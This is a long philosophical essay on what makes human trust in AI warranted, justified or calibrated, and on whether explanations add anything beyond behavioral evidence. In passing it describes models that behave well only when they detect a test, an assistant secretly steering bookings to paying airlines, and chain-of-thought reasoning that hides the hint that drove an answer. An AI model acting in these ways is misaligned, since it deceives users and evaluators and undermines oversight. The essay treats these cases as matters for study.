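| Zanotti and colleagues | C must include ethical requirements such as fairness | Capability, perception, vulnerability and risk |

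The causal test for warranted trust could still apply after all of these changes. For instance, researchers could make a model less fair and see whether people's trust fell. If the developer were the trustee, researchers would have to vary how carefully it checks its products, which is much harder to arrange.

Replacing capability with disposition would make the most practical difference. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test has the capability but not the disposition, so it would count as untrustworthy even if the contract did not specify ordinary use. Jacovi and colleagues could make this change without accepting that software has obligations.

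## Why causation does not make trust justified or proportionate

Other critics accept that people can trust software but doubt that having the right cause is enough to make that trust good. Ferrario and Loi point out that if trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them doesn't justify any particular level of trust. For example, a doctor's trust in a program may depend on what it can do and still be far too high.

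### Too high, or the wrong way round

The invented figures below show how three people's trust, rated from 0 to 100, changes with a model's accuracy. A rating of 75 means the person expects the model to be right 75 percent of the time.

| Accuracy of the model | Ana's trust | Ben's trust | Cleo's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 68 | 90 |
| 75% | 92 | 83 | 75 |
| 90% | 94 | 98 | 60 |

Ana's trust rises with accuracy, so it is warranted by the 2021 definition. But when the model is wrong four times in ten, she expects it to be wrong only once in ten. Her trust rises by 4 points while accuracy rises by 30, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. The three-step test would detect this because it uses the amount of change as a sign of how much trust is warranted. Ben's trust is always 8 points too high, but the test would not detect this because his trust rises point for point with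 accuracy.

Cleo trusts the model less as it gets better. She might judge it by how often it agrees with her own diagnoses, which are often wrong, so a more accurate model disagrees with her more. Doctors who blamed ulcers on stress would likewise have lost trust in a program that switched to recommending antibiotics. Ferrario and Loi don't discuss such a case, but it fits the definition, which requires only that a change in the model's capability will change the trust. Her trust changes by 30 points, as Ben's does, so a researcher who recorded only the size of the change would give them the same score.

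Jacovi and colleagues surely didn't mean to count Cleo's trust as warranted. They warn that trust that exceeds trustworthiness leads to misuse, and they define warranted distrust as distrust caused by a lack of capability. They also remark that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, as if trust with the right cause must also be at the right level.

Causation would nearly make trust justified and proportionate if trust and trustworthiness were both all-or-nothing. A user could then follow only four patterns: always trust the model, never trust it, trust it only when it can keep the contract, or trust it only when it can't. Requiring her trust to depend on the model's capability rules out the first two, and requiring that capability lead to trust rather than distrust rules out the last. But Jacovi and colleagues call an all-or-nothing view unrealistic because trust can vary by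 degree.

Later papers still treat the two ideas as one. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that Jacovi and colleagues use "warranted" for trust calibrated with trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, write that trust in an automated system counts as "appropriate, calibrated or warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it. But Ana's trust is caused by the system's trustworthiness and is neither appropriate nor calibrated.

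### Good grounds and the right cause

Ferrario and Loi want trust to be justified as well as warranted. They take their account of justification from Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, who argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque program's results if the program is reliable, meaning that it yields correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the program. For instance, a physician might compare its diagnoses with the ones he would have made without it. Philosophers disagree about whether a method's reliability is enough to justify a belief or the believer also needs evidence of it. Ferrario and Loi intend their account to suit both sides.

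To show that warranted trust can lack justification, they describe a physician who stops validating a program's outputs because a new feature shows him summary statistics about its training data. He may learn from the statistics how many patients the data cover, but not how often the program is right, so he has no good reason to stop checking.

It is less clear that the physician's trust is warranted. Good training data tend to produce both a good program and impressive statistics. If an engineer damaged the program but left the data alone, the physician would see the same statistics and trust the program as much as before. His trust might pass the causal test for a contract about openness, but he is trusting the program to make diagnoses.

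Suppose a radiologist tests a program on two old scans. On a scale of 0 to 100, she sets her trust at 100 if it gets both right, 50 if it gets one right and 0 if it gets neither. A more accurate program will tend to do better, so her trust depends on its capability and is warranted under the causal definition. But two scans are weak evidence of accuracy. A program that is only 60 percent accurate has a 36 percent chance of getting both right and receiving her complete trust.

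Trust can also be justified but not warranted, which is like reading the correct time from a stopped clock. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a careful test report on version 3 of a program, but its computers run version 4, which happens to be just as accurate. The doctors have good evidence and a true belief, but their trust does not depend on version 4's accuracy. They would have read the same report and trusted the program even if version 4 had been much worse.

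Ferrario and Loi consider such cases of little practical interest. That dismissal seems hasty for software that companies update every few weeks, and they end their paper by calling for research on a similar case. They write that public trust based on a good proxy, such as a brand's reputation, may be justified, but that researchers still have to find out whether it is warranted.

### Trusting as not checking

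Ferrario and Loi also build monitoring into their account. Like Baier, they treat trust as an alternative to vigilance. The philosopher Onora O'Neill took a similar view in her BBC Reith Lectures when she warned against trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter institutional control. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, had already distinguished three forms of trust on this basis:

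- Simple trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something without checking, in the absence of any belief about its trustworthiness.
- Reflective trust is the belief that it is trustworthy, whether or not the trustor checks.
- Paradigmatic trust combines the two.

In the 2019 paper, "control" means that the trustor gathers information about whether a potential trustee is reliable. In the 2022 paper, the term is monitoring, which takes place after the trustor has handed over the task. A hospital that tests a program for a month before buying it, then never checks its results again, has exercised control but isn't monitoring the program.

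Ferrario and Loi's ideal is paradigmatic trust that is both justified and warranted:

trustworthiness → justified belief in trustworthiness → less monitoring

Both arrows stand for causes, and the reduction in monitoring must itself be justified. The example of a physician illustrates the second arrow. He has read about a program's test results in a journal and rightly believes that it is trustworthy. He wishes he could check its outputs but is not free to. His belief is not the reason he doesn't monitor the program, so he falls short of the ideal.

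This physician's case also complicates Ferrario and Loi's claim that their account has the advantage of letting researchers measure trust by measuring monitoring. If a doctor used to check 80 of every 100 outputs and now checks 20, she may have come to trust the program, or she may have less time because more patients are waiting. Researchers would still have to find out which.

Ferrario and Loi then describe four physicians who differ in whether they have a justified and warranted belief in a program and in how much they monitor it.

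The trained, technology-savvy physician has used the program many times, knows the errors it tends to make and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers. If he hardly monitors it because of what he has learned, he meets the ideal. The careful physician finds the program useful but thinks it trustworthy only when a skilled doctor supervises it to catch its obvious errors. He monitors it closely and has merely reflective trust.

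The enthusiast hardly monitors the program either, but only because colleagues casually praised it or because it is easy to use. His trust is either simple or paradigmatic but unwarranted. The skeptic started his job a few days ago, has never used the program and checks everything. He has little or no trust in it, which is the right amount for now.

This scheme assumes that a belief is either both justified and warranted or neither, which Ferrario and Loi admit is a simplification. It therefore cannot classify their own example of the physician with the data summaries, whose trust they call warranted but not justified. More trust also does not always improve medical care. If the program makes errors that a doctor can catch, patients are safer with the careful physician than with someone who trusts it more. Ferrario and Loi agree, and then ask whether the public should trust the AI and its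 user as a pair.

Monitoring can also produce trust. A doctor who checks 200 of a program's outputs and finds them sound may then stop checking. Ferrario and Loi reply that the checks can't retrospectively raise her trust in those 200 cases. Their reply is consistent, but it means that a doctor gathering good grounds for trust does not yet trust the program on those cases, even if she already expects it to be right. Mayer and colleagues, who separate trust from monitoring, could say that she trusts it all along.

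Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the contrast between reliance and trust with a matter of degree. He treats trust as a property of reliance, its efficiency, which depends on how much monitoring a person invests and what she expects to gain. On this view, all reliance involves some trust, including the careful physician's. Ferrario no longer has to explain why the absence of checking should turn reliance into trust, which was Durán and Pozzi's objection to the earlier account. But he gives up the idea that a person can rely on something without trusting it at all, as Baier's customers relied on their fellow shoppers.

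### Four standards for good trust

The standards in the table below differ, and trust can meet any one of them and still be flawed. Jacovi and colleagues attribute the "not betrayed" test to sociology.

| Standard | What it requires | Trust that meets it but is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted | The trust would change if the model's capability changed | Ana's trust is 90 when the model is 60 percent accurate |
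| Justified | The trustor, or the way she formed her belief, supplies good grounds | A doctor relies on a convincing test report that someone has forged |
| Calibrated | The level of trust matches the level of trustworthiness | A doctor's trust of 80 fits a program that is 80 percent accurate, but she bases it on the elegant screens |
| Not betrayed | The trustee did what the trustor trusted it to do | A patient follows a program that guesses, and it guesses right |

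The test of betrayal can also condemn good trust, as when a capable person breaks a promise because of a cold.

The forged report is an example from Baltes and colleagues, who use it to distinguish justified trust from calibrated trust. If the report greatly overstates a system's performance, someone who believes the report has good grounds for trusting the system but trusts it too much. Baltes and colleagues also mention the converse, trust that is calibrated only by luck.

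Calibrated trust may lack the right cause even if it matches trustworthiness at every level a researcher observes. Suppose three companies sell programs that are 60, 75 and 90 percent accurate, and the companies with better programs also have better screens. A doctor who judges the programs only by their screens might rate her trust at exactly 60, 75 and 90. But if someone secretly swapped the programs and left the screens in place, her ratings would stay the same and no longer match the programs' accuracy. Ferrario and Loi are therefore right that calibrated trust need not be warranted, even though they read calibration as a match at all levels.

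Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues expect warranted trust to be mostly appropriate, meaning that it matches the AI's trustworthiness, but hold that appropriate trust need not be warranted. In their example, a shopping website's polished design leads a visitor to trust its content although she has no detailed evidence about the products. The example supports their point only if the content deserves the trust she gives it, and they don't say whether it does. They also explain the case by her lack of evidence, which would make her trust unjustified. Her trust is unwarranted because the design caused it, as with the elegant screens.

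Calibration is also difficult when a decision has no clear right answer. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail, and an AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees, and the hiker gets caught in a storm, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Researchers can check the distance, but they have no comparable standard for judging whether taking the left path was a good decision, since she might also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol add that an AI may change what its users want, and so change the benchmark for judging it.

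They accept that calibration works for well-defined problems. Under the 2021 definition, the hiker's trust in the contract "recommend the shorter path" may be perfectly calibrated. If she made a mistake, it was treating that contract as the one that mattered in a storm.

### Assistants that act for their users

Trust is harder to justify when an AI books flights, spends money or sends messages on a person's behalf. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users of such assistants have to consider alignment as well as competence. An assistant is competent if it can do what it is supposed to do, and aligned if it fits the user's values and interests. Its developers need competence to build a capable assistant, and also need the right motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

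One of their examples is a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when its developer designed it to favor airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. She might check 50 bookings and find every date and name correct. That would be good evidence of the assistant's competence but little evidence of its alignment, because she never sees the cheaper flights it passed over.

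Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the design of the assistant, the practices of the company and oversight by outside bodies. They say this evidence can signal trustworthiness but not fully prove it, because an assistant with some autonomy always leaves some uncertainty. In their view, the more evidence a user has, the less she needs to trust.

Trust can be called "justified" in two senses. It can mean that the user has good reason, given her evidence, to believe that the assistant is trustworthy, or that the assistant really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified in both senses without being caused by the assistant's trustworthiness. The doctors who trusted version 4 after reading the report on version 3 had good evidence, and version 4 was trustworthy, but their trust was still unwarranted because version 4's trustworthiness didn't cause it.

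The contract in the 2021 definition can cover much of what Manzini and colleagues call alignment. If a user trusts the assistant to "book the flight that suits me best", the paid placements break the contract she trusts it to keep. But the definition doesn't include her evidence, so she can't use it to judge whether 50 correct bookings are a reason to trust the assistant to keep that contract.

### Repairing the definition

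The easiest repair is a condition on direction. In the notation used earlier for warranted trust, K is the model's capability, T is the person's expected trust and B is the background. Trust should never fall as capability rises:

if k₂ > k₁, then T[do(K = k₂), B] ≥ T[do(K = k₁), B]

Trust should also rise somewhere in the range that matters, or constant trust would pass. This excludes Cleo and keeps Ana and Ben. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, propose a similar condition for the cues people use to judge a model, such as performance figures or explanations. They want a good cue to produce "consistent changes" in the model's quality and in people's trust. Jacovi and colleagues could adopt the condition without giving anything up, since they already want trust to come from capability and distrust from the lack of it.

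A condition on proportion would require trust to stay within some margin ε of capability at every level k in the range:

|T[do(K = k), B] − k| ≤ ε

With a margin of 5 points, Ana meets the condition only at 90 percent accuracy, Cleo only at 75 percent, and Ben never. The doctor who goes by the screens does not meet it either, because the condition concerns what happens when someone changes the program itself. If the margin is small compared with the range, any trust that meets this condition is also warranted.

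The definition could include this condition if T were the person's estimate of how often the model will keep the contract, because T and K would then share a scale. The condition would work less well if T were her willingness to be vulnerable, which reasonably depends on the stakes. A doctor who correctly believes that a program is right 90 percent of the time may let it schedule follow-up visits but not set doses. When nobody can establish how often the AI is right, as with the hiker's larger decision, researchers have no value of K to compare with her trust.

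A condition on the grounds for trust is harder to incorporate. The radiologist who tested a program on two scans meets both of the other conditions, because T is an average over what she might see. If the program is 60 percent accurate, she has a 36 percent chance of a trust of 100, a 48 percent chance of 50 and a 16 percent chance of 0, which averages to 60. If it is 90 percent accurate, the average is 90. Her expected trust equals the program's accuracy at every level, although her actual trust is usually well above or below it.

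Jacovi and colleagues could deal with part of this by requiring her actual trust, not just her average trust, to be close to the program's capability most of the time. If the program were 60 percent accurate and she used 200 scans instead of two, she would have about a 96 percent chance of ending up within 7 points of that figure. That would satisfy people who think a reliable method is enough for justification. Those who also want her to have reasons of her own would need to add her evidence to the definition, which now mentions only her, the model and the contract.

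## The argument that behavior is the only evidence needed

Anyone who trusts an AI to keep a contract expects it to do certain things. A user who studies the model's reasoning and one who studies its test results are then both trying to predict what it will do, and intrinsic trust may be only a roundabout form of extrinsic trust. The argument has five steps:

1. A contract describes what the AI will do.
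2. Evidence that the AI will keep the contract is therefore evidence about its future behavior.
3. An explanation of its reasoning helps only as far as it helps to predict that behavior.
4. Tests can support the same predictions without an explanation.
5. Users therefore need only evidence from behavior, and intrinsic trust is not a separate kind of trust.

People who argue this way often run together three claims:

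- Explanations are unnecessary, because a user can have good grounds for trust without one.
- Explanations are insufficient, because a user who has one still lacks good grounds until somebody tests the model.
- Explanations are not a distinct kind of evidence, because they offer only another prediction of behavior.

None of these claims implies the others. For example, a court may convict a burglar on his fingerprints or on a neighbor's testimony. Either can be unnecessary if the other is good enough, but they are still different kinds of evidence. In the argument above, step 4 supports only the claim that explanations are unnecessary, and no step supports the claim that they are insufficient.

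### Justified belief in an opaque program

Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a cup on the table even if she knows nothing about optics. According to process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, her belief is justified because the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe how Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the theory to computers in 2018 under the name "computational reliabilism". On their definition, a person's belief in a computer's result is justified if a reliable computational process produced the belief.

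Durán and Jongsma (2021) use this theory to argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque program, for example about a chemotherapy dose. They describe their theory as a solution to opacity that "makes no attempts to solve it", in a passage quoted in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026).

Computational reliabilism also demands reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

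- verification and validation, which check that a program was built correctly and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when conditions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

The last of these goes beyond test results. Buijsman points out that a program for identifying criminals by their faces, like the one Durán and Pozzi describe, would not count as reliable even if it did well on an accuracy test, because experts do not consider the shape of a face a good indicator of crime. This verdict is sensible, but it requires knowing what the program uses and having a view about what it ought to use, which are close to the two conditions for intrinsic trust. In this case, the experts only need to know that the input is a photograph. If the program received a whole case file with a photograph attached, they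 would need to find out whether the photograph affected its output.

Durán and Jongsma seem undecided about how much to exclude. Ferrario and Loi quote them saying that more transparency is not always necessary, and elsewhere that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. Ferrario and Loi think the first statement fits the theory better, but the case of the faces is a reason to take the second seriously.

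Schmidt and Blatt object instead that a person's belief never comes from a computer alone. Suppose a police officer steers a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, and the screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may take this as beyond doubt, whereas one who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable process for the other, and testing the software alone cannot establish which. Schmidt and Blatt also object that the theory sets no threshold for reliability, and they think this threshold should rise with the moral stakes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary of Durán and Jongsma's paper that even a justified belief may not justify acting on it.

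### Certificates and a ladder of access

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the broadest case for relying on behavior. He starts from the contracts of the 2021 paper but treats an AI strictly as a tool, a function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. (If the program uses random numbers, he counts them as part of the input.) A contract then has three parts: the inputs the model will face, the tasks that measure its behavior on them, and a rule that decides whether the result is a success. Shen's trustworthiness score is a probability:

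P(the model succeeds on the contract | B)

B stands for the available evidence about behavior, so two people with different evidence can give the same model different scores. Under the 2021 definition, the score is an estimate of trustworthiness, not trustworthiness itself.

Shen uses the term "behavior certificate" for a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about what the model will do. Some certificates come from running the finished model on new data, and others come from its design. For example, if developers trained an image classifier on rotated copies of its pictures, it should give roughly the same answer when a picture is turned. Explanations can produce certificates too. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis shows that a model uses spoons to identify pictures of chocolate sauce, so it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon.

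Shen grades certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, how relevant it is to the contract, and how easily people can understand it. Early medical AI often did badly on the first criterion. Developers tested a model only on data from hospital A and concluded that it would work at hospital B.

Shen then ranks how much access a person has to a model:

| Level | What the person can do |
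|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because she does not know that the model exists |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs, but run the model only to a limited extent |
| 2 | Run the model at will, without seeing inside it |
| 3 | Run the model at will and understand how it works |

He argues that level 2 is enough to evaluate trust. If every task in the contract is a computable measure of the model's behavior, someone who can run the model on any input can compute the result without level 3, so interpretability is unnecessary.

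The proof is short because Shen has already defined contracts in terms of behavior. It also assumes that the tester can get suitable inputs and, where the contract is about accuracy, the right answers. Shen admits that this may take enormous effort. It is harder still if the model recognizes tests, because the tester then needs inputs that the model cannot distinguish from real ones.

Shen argues that interpretability is also insufficient by considering someone who understands how a model works but cannot run it. Engineers may trust a short program after reading the code, but they test a long one. Doctors want trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is convincing. These are good reasons to test complicated models, and Shen limits his conclusion to "many real problems", but in his subtitle he drops that limit and says that interpretability is not sufficient. A specialist who reads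 the small decision tree for iron tablets can work out every recommendation by hand. She would need results from patients only to know whether the recommendations help them.

### The doctor checks so that the patient can trust

Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations can improve medical decisions but deny that they improve a doctor's trust in the AI, because they regard trust as the absence of monitoring and using an explanation as a form of monitoring.

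They describe an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with a program about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because on average it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. He then looks at a saliency map, sees that the highlighted areas are far from the lesion, and follows his own judgment. The explanation helps him by giving him a better way to check the program, but it does not make him trust the program more.

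One could object that developers also use explanations to find and fix faults, and that a patient who learns of this has a reason to trust the program. Ferrario and Loi reply that the repaired program's reliability is what matters, and developers can measure that without any explanation. Ferrario and Loi would not want doctors to check an explainable program less than an opaque one that has succeeded in far more cases, and in more varied ones.

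For the patient, however, the relevant trustee may be the doctor and the program together. Explanations can make this pair more reliable if they help the doctor catch errors. They may also be better evidence about the pair than about the program alone, since nobody has large sets of test data on how each doctor works with the program. Ferrario and Loi conclude that the public can trust AI only if it trusts users not to trust AI completely.

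Evidence about a program's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a person and the program perform together. Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those who worked alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. Those advised by an AI that was 86 percent accurate were right 53.9 percent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. Buijsman concedes that common kinds of explanation have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, although a few studies found that explanations designed to make checking easier did reduce overreliance.

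Ferrario and Loi's claim about doctors is less secure, because an explanation can also show which checks to drop. Suppose a doctor orders a second scan for all 100 of a program's diagnoses. After she gets saliency maps, she orders one only for the 30 cases where the highlights look odd. Ferrario and Loi could fairly ask for proof that the other 70 diagnoses are right more often than the 30. A hospital could supply that proof from the program's behavior by counting errors in each group, but it could not sort the cases into those groups without the explanations.

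### The alien recipe machine

In 2025, three philosophers debated in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* whether an opaque AI can be an appropriate object of trust. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but not for the kinds that suit AI.

Baron explains the difference in a radio interview, *AI, reliability and trust* (Philosopher's Zone, 2025). If you trust a friend to look after your cat because you believe she cares about you or feels obliged to do it, you need some understanding of why she acts as she does. Like Ryan, Baron thinks current AI has no goodwill or moral commitments, so it would be a mistake to trust it in this way. For more moderate kinds of trust, such as giving something discretion or relying on it without constantly questioning it, a good record can be enough. Baron imagines finding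 an alien device in a field that recommends recipes. If its recipes have suited your taste for long enough, you can reasonably rely on it, even if nobody could ever explain how it works.

Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson defends Baron's case, which he considers stronger than Fan allows.

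Baron's case requires past successes to be a good guide to future ones, which Robertson calls a sound inductive basis. Suppose the owner of the recipe machine has enjoyed 500 of its dinners and then develops a nut allergy. Those dinners are evidence that the machine suits her taste, but not that its recipes are now safe for her. She cannot look inside the machine to see how it treats allergies, which gives Fan's position some force. But she can ask for 50 recipes without nuts and read the ingredients before she cooks. Because the machine is opaque, she needs new evidence for a new contract, but it doesn't follow that she should never trust it.

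Baron still sees value in explanations. He says they make reliance easier, and that people might choose to give up some efficiency to live with systems they understand.

### A scan reader that goes by the hospital's mark

Gathering new evidence is harder when nobody realizes that the contract has changed. Suppose a program reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. At the hospital where its developers trained and tested it, every image has a small mark in one corner that shows whether it came from the emergency department or the screening clinic. Pneumonia is present in 95 percent of the emergency images and 5 percent of the screening images. The program has learned to report pneumonia when it detects the emergency mark and healthy lungs when it detects the screening mark, so it reads 95 percent of marked images correctly. When there is no mark, it has to go by the lungs and is right only 60 percent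 of the time.

| Where the program is used | Marked images | Unmarked images | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital that tested it | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| A hospital that also receives outside scans | 800 | 200 | 760 + 120 = 880 |
| A hospital that does not use the mark | 0 | 1,000 | 600 |

A buyer at the third hospital who sees only the test result will expect 95 percent accuracy. A radiologist who sees that the explanations for a few images all highlight the corner can predict the failure before anyone at the third hospital has labeled any scans. Shen accepts this advantage, writing that interpretability can reveal a model's limitations with little or no data but is much less useful for proving that a model will do well. If the highlights had covered the lungs, the radiologist still would not know whether the program reads lungs correctly.

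A defender of step 4 can correctly answer that tests would have found the problem too. The program would get about 12 of 20 unmarked images right, whereas one that was really 95 percent accurate would do that badly only about three times in a million. But somebody has to think of testing the unmarked images separately. If images differ in 20 yes-or-no ways, such as the make of the scanner or the sex of the patient, there are more than a million combinations, and no hospital can test them all. So tests alone could in principle find the fault, but in practice testers may need explanations to know where to look.

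Explanations can also help with a single patient. Suppose a woman at the screening clinic has early pneumonia, and the program reports that her lungs are healthy. The program is right on 95 percent of screening images, but it calls everyone at the clinic healthy, so out of 1,000 people screened, it will miss all 50 who have pneumonia. Her doctor already knew that 95 percent of the people screened are healthy, so the program's answer gives him no new information. If an explanation shows him that the answer came from the mark, he knows that he has to read the image himself. He could also run a purely behavioral test of this one case by erasing the mark and running the program again, but he would have to suspect the mark first.

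### When the contract is about reasons

People subject to a decision may want to dispute its reasoning rather than the facts, and Buijsman argues that they can't do so without knowing what led to it. Suppose a council's AI denies a housing grant to an applicant whose data are all correct. Knowing that the system is accurate doesn't give her grounds to dispute its reasoning. Buijsman adds that information about the system's goals and error rates would help her challenge the system as a whole, but not the decision about her. Cheon (2025) also holds that explanations serve the warranted trust of the people who receive decisions.

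Discrimination is the hardest case for the argument from behavior. Buijsman reports Maya Krishnan's view that developers can identify bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed, and correct it without needing an explainable model. That works for a contract about outcomes, such as "reject the same share of applicants from each group", but not for the contract "never reject anyone because of her ethnicity". For example, a credit model might reject 30 of 100 applicants from each of two groups. It rejects all 30 in the first group for low income, but in the second it rejects 20 for low income and 10 because of their ethnicity. The rejection rates match, even though those 10 rejections violate the second contract.

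A tester could catch this by changing only the applicants' stated ethnicity and running the model again. If the model infers ethnicity from names, schools and streets, she would have to vary those too, and might not think of all of them. As with the mark, the right test exists, but she needs some idea of the model's reasoning to find it.

One kind of contract cannot be checked by any such test. Imagine two credit models that give the same output for every possible input, but only one estimates each applicant's ethnicity and uses the estimate. Nobody can tell them apart by running them. Shen's proof does not cover a contract that forbids the estimate, because he counts only measures of behavior. Some people will think the difference doesn't matter, because every applicant would get the same decision from either model. Others will think that a lender that promised not to consider ethnicity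 has broken its promise by using the model that estimates it. For them, step 1 is false, because a contract can describe how an AI decides as well as what it decides.

The law sometimes makes an explanation part of the contract. Shen notes that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, creditors who refuse credit must identify the main factors in an applicant's credit score. Ferrario and Loi warn that writing explainability into a contract does not prove that explanations foster trust. That warning is fair for explanations in general, but a lender bound by the Act still has to provide an explanation.

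### When explanation fails between willing people

An explanation may be unavailable even where it would help. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that explanation can fail even if both sides are honest, rational and eager to succeed, communicate perfectly, and share some knowledge. They treat explaining as a search through the explainer's network of connected concepts for one that the listener also knows and that leads to the idea being explained. In their example, an engineer might explain a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, by comparing it to a doctor's habit of seeking second opinions, but she may run out of time if she starts with the mathematics instead.

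The simplest version of their model assumes that every concept is connected to every other. If the explainer knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the average number of attempts she needs is

N / (K + 1)

With 100 concepts, she needs 20 attempts on average if they share four, but only four attempts if they share 24.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure makes it less likely that the engineer and the doctor share many concepts. Suppose the engineer knows 100 concepts, including the one she has to explain, and both think it equally likely that they share eight of the other 99 or none. They gain 100 points if they succeed and lose 2 for each attempt. The first attempt has about a 4 percent chance of success, so it is worth about 4 points and they go ahead. After 15 failures, the chance that they share any concepts has fallen from 50 to about 20 percent, and the next attempt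 is worth slightly less than 2 points, so the rational choice is to stop. If they do share eight concepts, there is about a 25 percent chance that they will give up before finding one.

Real explainers do better than this because they can ask a doctor what she already knows. Still, the model shows that a user may not get a good explanation even when one exists. Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI because nobody can explain it to them, which reverses the usual advice to explain first and earn trust afterwards.

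They do not welcome this, because someone who trusts an answer without understanding it cannot easily adapt it to a new problem or teach it to others. They also worry that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may lead people to ask for fewer explanations later. But their model leaves out test results. A doctor who gives up on understanding the random forest can still ask how often it has been right, so she doesn't have to choose between an explanation and blind faith.

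### Two routes to the same prediction

Step 3 is true of most contracts. A user who trusts a program to find pneumonia, for example, cares about its reasoning only as far as it affects what the program finds. Similarly, people who cross a bridge care about its design only as far as it affects whether the bridge holds, but the design is still evidence of whether it will. An engineer can calculate from the design and the steel how much weight the bridge will bear, or she can drive loaded trucks across it. These methods provide different kinds of evidence, and one can reveal an error in the other.

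The radiologist based her warning about the third hospital on the highlights and her medical knowledge, not on the program's record, which was excellent. She knew that pneumonia affects the lungs and not the corner of an X-ray, which doctors had learned from patients long before the program existed. Explanations like these highlights let a user apply existing knowledge of the world to a program that nobody has yet tested in the relevant conditions.

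Intrinsic trust therefore depends on observation, but not only of the AI. The two kinds of evidence also fail for different reasons. The test result misled the buyer because every image in the test had the mark. If the highlights had been unfaithful, the radiologist's warning would have been right only by luck.

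## Whether an explanation is more than another output

Intrinsic trust requires the model's true reasoning, but users seldom see that directly. They see an explanation produced by a program, such as the radiologist's heat map or a paragraph of text, and it can be wrong as easily as a diagnosis can.

### Convincing and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the way a model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg, who were two of the four people who defined trust in AI the following year, imagine a judge using a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge believes that the explanation describes how the program reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the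 worst outcome here, because an obviously silly one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Researchers cannot measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Researchers also cannot infer that an explanation is faithful because it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, even though every highlight is unfaithful. In the 2021 paper's terms, these users would have extrinsic trust at best,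 because they would be following a pattern in the system's outputs.

Researchers can treat an explanation as a claim and test it. If a heat map marks three words as the most important, they can delete those words and see whether the output changes. Such tests rest on assumptions that researchers rarely stated, and Jacovi and Goldberg set out three without endorsing them. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two credit models violate this assumption, because they always agree although only one estimates ethnicity. Under the assumption, a method that correctly reported the estimate in one model and its absence in the other would count as unfaithful, because it explained identical decisions differently.

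Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and a critic can always find a case where it is wrong. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by type of input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions.

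The 2021 paper does not include this idea in its definition of intrinsic trust, which requires the user to comprehend "the true reasoning process of the model". If the user must comprehend the whole process, hardly anyone has intrinsic trust in a large network. A more sensible reading is that the explanation must be faithful about whatever the user has priors about, such as the use of commas.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

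Language models are now the hardest case. Many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The steps often read like a colleague's working, and a user can compare them line by line with her own idea of good reasoning, so they look like an ideal source of intrinsic trust.

The standard test of whether such text is faithful has four steps:

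1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint presumably caused the switch.
4. Count how many of the written explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is a rate:

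faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

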